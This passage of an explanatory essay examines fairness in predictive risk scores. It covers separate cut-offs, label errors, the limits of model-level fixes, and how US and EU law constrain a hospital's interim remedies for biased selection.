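Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and a model correctly estimates everyone's risk of needing care as either 60% or 40%. In the first group 90 people have the higher risk, and in the second 50 do. If a hospital selects everyone with a risk above 50%, it finds 54 of the 58 expected cases in the first group, or 93%, but only 30 of the 50 in the second, or 60%. To find a larger share of the second group's cases, the hospital would have to select people with a 40% risk there while refusing people with the same risk in the first group.

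This argument works only if the estimates are accurate for the *true* outcome. In version 1, 200 people who certainly need care have a score of 0.4, and treating everyone with that score alike leaves all 200 without support. Group B's true positive rate of 0% is a good reason for the hospital to check its labels, which supports Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's use of error rates.

Once the hospital has checked, both sides could accept a lower cut-off for group B. If the hospital knows that it misses a random 60% of group B's cases in its records, cut-offs of 0.2 for group B and 0.5 for group A treat people with the same true risk alike. The purpose of this adjustment is to correct a known error in the scores, though it also happens to equalize error rates in this example. A hospital that equalizes error rates without knowing of such an error is assuming that the rates ought to be equal, and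 the example with two correct sets of estimates shows how that assumption can be wrong.

### When the cause lies outside the model

Narayanan objects more broadly that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the institution and the people who act on the scores. He argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair by itself is a category error, because we can learn little from its statistics about what happens to people. This objection also applies to correcting labels.

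One of the essay's examples is Kentucky, where introducing risk scores helped white defendants more than Black defendants. Judges in mostly white rural counties responded by relaxing their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban counties did. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. No correction to the training data would have changed the judges' response.

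In another example, the data may have been accurate. In 2016, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost and efficiency, and the service reached over double the share of white residents that it did of Black residents. Narayanan suspects that the choice reflected segregation and income differences. In Narayanan's view, democratic politics should decide how far a company should make up for such a history, and no fairness formula can settle the question.

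Sometimes the problem may be the practice the model is used for. Narayanan cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded from the answers that jailing someone before trial does so much harm that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. If they are right, courts should stop jailing people before trial because they are predicted to be dangerous, even though equalizing the tools' error rates would improve the practice.

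The answer to this objection depends on which harm one wants to remove. If the harm is that sick people in group B miss out on nursing support, correcting the labels in version 1 removes it, even if the hospital never finds out why its staff recorded so little. If the harm is that people in group B fall ill more often because they are poor, better labels treat only a symptom. A hospital can be responsible for the first harm even if it cannot end the second. In the health-cost case, too, a new target changed which patients the model would select, although the health system still spent less on Black patients.

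Narayanan's essay also contains a reply to its own argument. Bias is much easier to measure in one central algorithm than in thousands of separate human decisions, and such measurements have brought new attention to old injustices. A corrected model can do good while the wider problem remains, provided its owner doesn't claim that the correction solves that problem. The essay's argument is more convincing as advice to look beyond the model as well. If doctors ignore the scores for one group, or people can't travel to appointments, further work on the data will be wasted.

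### What American law allows

American law restricts group-specific cut-offs most clearly in hiring. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It has no exception for employers who want to correct a biased test. A legal review, *The Civil Rights Act of 1991*, describes the section as a ban on "race norming", or scoring people relative to others of their own race.

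Employers can also be liable for disparate impact, when a practice disadvantages a group without any intent to discriminate. They may therefore have to address a gap that they are not allowed to close with separate cut-offs. Throwing out the results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. An employer takes less legal risk if it improves the test or the model before scoring anyone, or applies one lower cut-off to all applicants.

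Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, warns that courts could end up allowing a biased model and forbidding its correction. Most technical fixes use protected attributes such as race, or proxies for them, whereas American law strongly prefers decisions that ignore them. Fear of liability has even discouraged developers from measuring bias. Xiang proposes using causal evidence to resolve the conflict. Since the law generally defines discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected attribute, a developer who could show that an adjustment cancels an effect of race in the data would have a better defence.

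The ban on separate cut-offs for employment tests does not cover patients, but hospitals have their own rules. Under a 2024 regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, health organisations with federal funding must not discriminate through these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. According to a letter from HHS, the federal health department, the rule does not prescribe particular steps for identifying the risk. The duty to identify tools leaves a large gap because it depends on their inputs. For example, the cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race.

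A court struck down other parts of the regulation in October 2025, but the rest remains in force (Federal Register, June 2026). Federal agencies have since narrowed what they treat as discrimination. Under a new rule, the health department no longer uses disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, which bars discrimination by race or national origin in organisations with federal funding (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). The Education Department made a similar change for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). A hospital with an unintended racial gap is therefore less likely to face federal enforcement now. Agencies cannot abolish disparate impact claims in employment this way, because Congress wrote them into the statute.

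A hospital that sets a separate cut-off by race takes a legal risk. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard's use of race in admissions violated Title VI, which also applies to hospitals that receive federal funding. The case was not about medical care, but a hospital would be wise to look first for a fix that doesn't depend on race.

### What European law requires

*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could endanger people, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. Developers must also address their assumptions about what the data measure, such as the use of costs to represent need. A separate cut-off would hardly satisfy these duties by itself, because it leaves the data unexamined.

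These duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name. A hospital that buys a system is usually a deployer, but it can become the provider of a high-risk system by making a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. It is unclear whether a new cut-off would count, so the hospital should ask the vendor whether the original assessment allows for one.

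To look for bias, a developer usually needs to know which groups people belong to, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias. A July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. It does not require those it newly covers to look for bias. An organisation may use the data only if nothing else would work, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must protect the data, record why it needed them, share them with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

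A one-time repair fits the requirement to delete the data better than a separate cut-off does, because using the cut-off requires knowing every new patient's group for as long as it is in use. It is uncertain whether Article 4a would permit a hospital to rely on such a cut-off for years.

The amendment is already in force, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms, but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) reports that these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from August 2028 to the remaining high-risk systems. Article 10 therefore does not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

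### A hospital with a year to wait

Suppose the hospital discovers today that its model selects far fewer people from group B, and that better labels will take a year. It should first check the scores below the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off can help if many people in group B score 0.4, as in version 1, but not if everyone below the cut-off scores 0, as in version 2.

A score of 0.4 has two possible explanations. The hospital may have missed 60% of the group's cases, in which case all 200 people need care, or the records may be right, in which case only 80 do. If $q$ is the probability that the hospital gives to the first explanation, the chance that any one of the 200 needs care is

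$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6q.$$

This exceeds the usual cut-off of 0.5 when $q$ is more than one in six. A hospital that can add places should therefore lower the cut-off even if it thinks under-recording is the less likely explanation. It can then check quickly by having nurses visit ten of the 120 people without a recorded need. All ten will need care under the first explanation and none under the second. Real results would be more mixed, but even a small sample would be informative.

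If the hospital has only 200 places, each place it gives to someone in group B is taken from someone in group A who certainly needs care. A lower cut-off then cannot increase the number of people in need who get support, so the argument for it is that it shares the places fairly. Narayanan points out that budgets are rarely as fixed as analysts assume. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, spending on more places does more good than spending on better predictions.

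The hospital may not need separate cut-offs. In version 1, a cut-off of 0.2 for everybody selects the same 200 people in group B and nobody new in group A, whose healthy members score 0. With real scores, a lower common cut-off would also select more healthy people, and the hospital would have to weigh the cost of their places against the legal risk of separate cut-offs.

In version 2, the hospital could leave the model unchanged and add another way into the programme. It could offer the short questionnaire from the section on data correction to everyone without clinic records, in both groups, and give a place to each person the questionnaire flags. This would reach 108 of the 120 missed people. It would also give places to about 80 healthy people, 40 from each group.

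The table gives a defensible interim fix for each suspected cause.

| Suspected cause | Interim fix | When to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from one group | Doctors review that group's borderline cases | A model trained on more cases makes fewer errors on the group |
| A model too simple for one group | Doctors review borderline cases, if the hospital can't retrain at once | A more flexible model replaces it |
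| Inputs that reveal too little about one group | A questionnaire or second assessment | The model uses the new information |
| Need that staff fail to record at random | A lower cut-off, based on a sample of examined patients | A model trained on corrected labels works without it |
| Need that goes unrecorded because people lack access to care | Outreach and a separate route into the programme | People in the group can reach a clinic and their records show their need |
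| A wrong target | Among patients with similar scores, choose the sickest | The model predicts a better target |
| Selection bias | Cut-offs based on a random sample of the population | The training data match the population |
| A real difference in risk | No change to the cut-off | Not applicable, but check the labels again at the next audit |
| Unknown | Doctors review people just below the cut-off, and staff examine a random sample of the rest | The sample points to a cause, ideally within three months |

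Whatever the cause of the bias, patients and their doctors should be able to request a place in the programme if the model did not select them. Narayanan notes that such appeals have been harder to secure than statistical fixes, partly because they require staff. Appeals also depend on people knowing that the programme exists, so without outreach they would help few of the 120 in version 2.

Before the fix starts, the hospital should write down:

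1. The size of the gap, the suspected cause and the evidence for it.
2. The exact change, who approved it and on what legal basis.
3. How many people in each group it should help, and who might lose a place.
4. Who is responsible for collecting better labels, with what budget and by what date.
5. What result would show that the suspected cause was wrong.

Every three months while the fix is in use, staff should compare its decisions with those the old rule would have made, and review the cases of a few people who gained or lost a place. A European hospital that has to delete individual data on ethnicity can still keep anonymous totals for each group.

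The fix should expire when the new labels arrive or after a year, whichever comes first. The hospital should review it sooner if the vendor changes the model or the examinations contradict the suspected cause. If the year ends without better labels, the hospital should decide whether to renew the fix, replace it or stop using the model. It should not restore the old cut-off automatically, because in version 1 that would leave 200 people without support again. Someone with the power to pay for the missing labels should have to approve any renewal.
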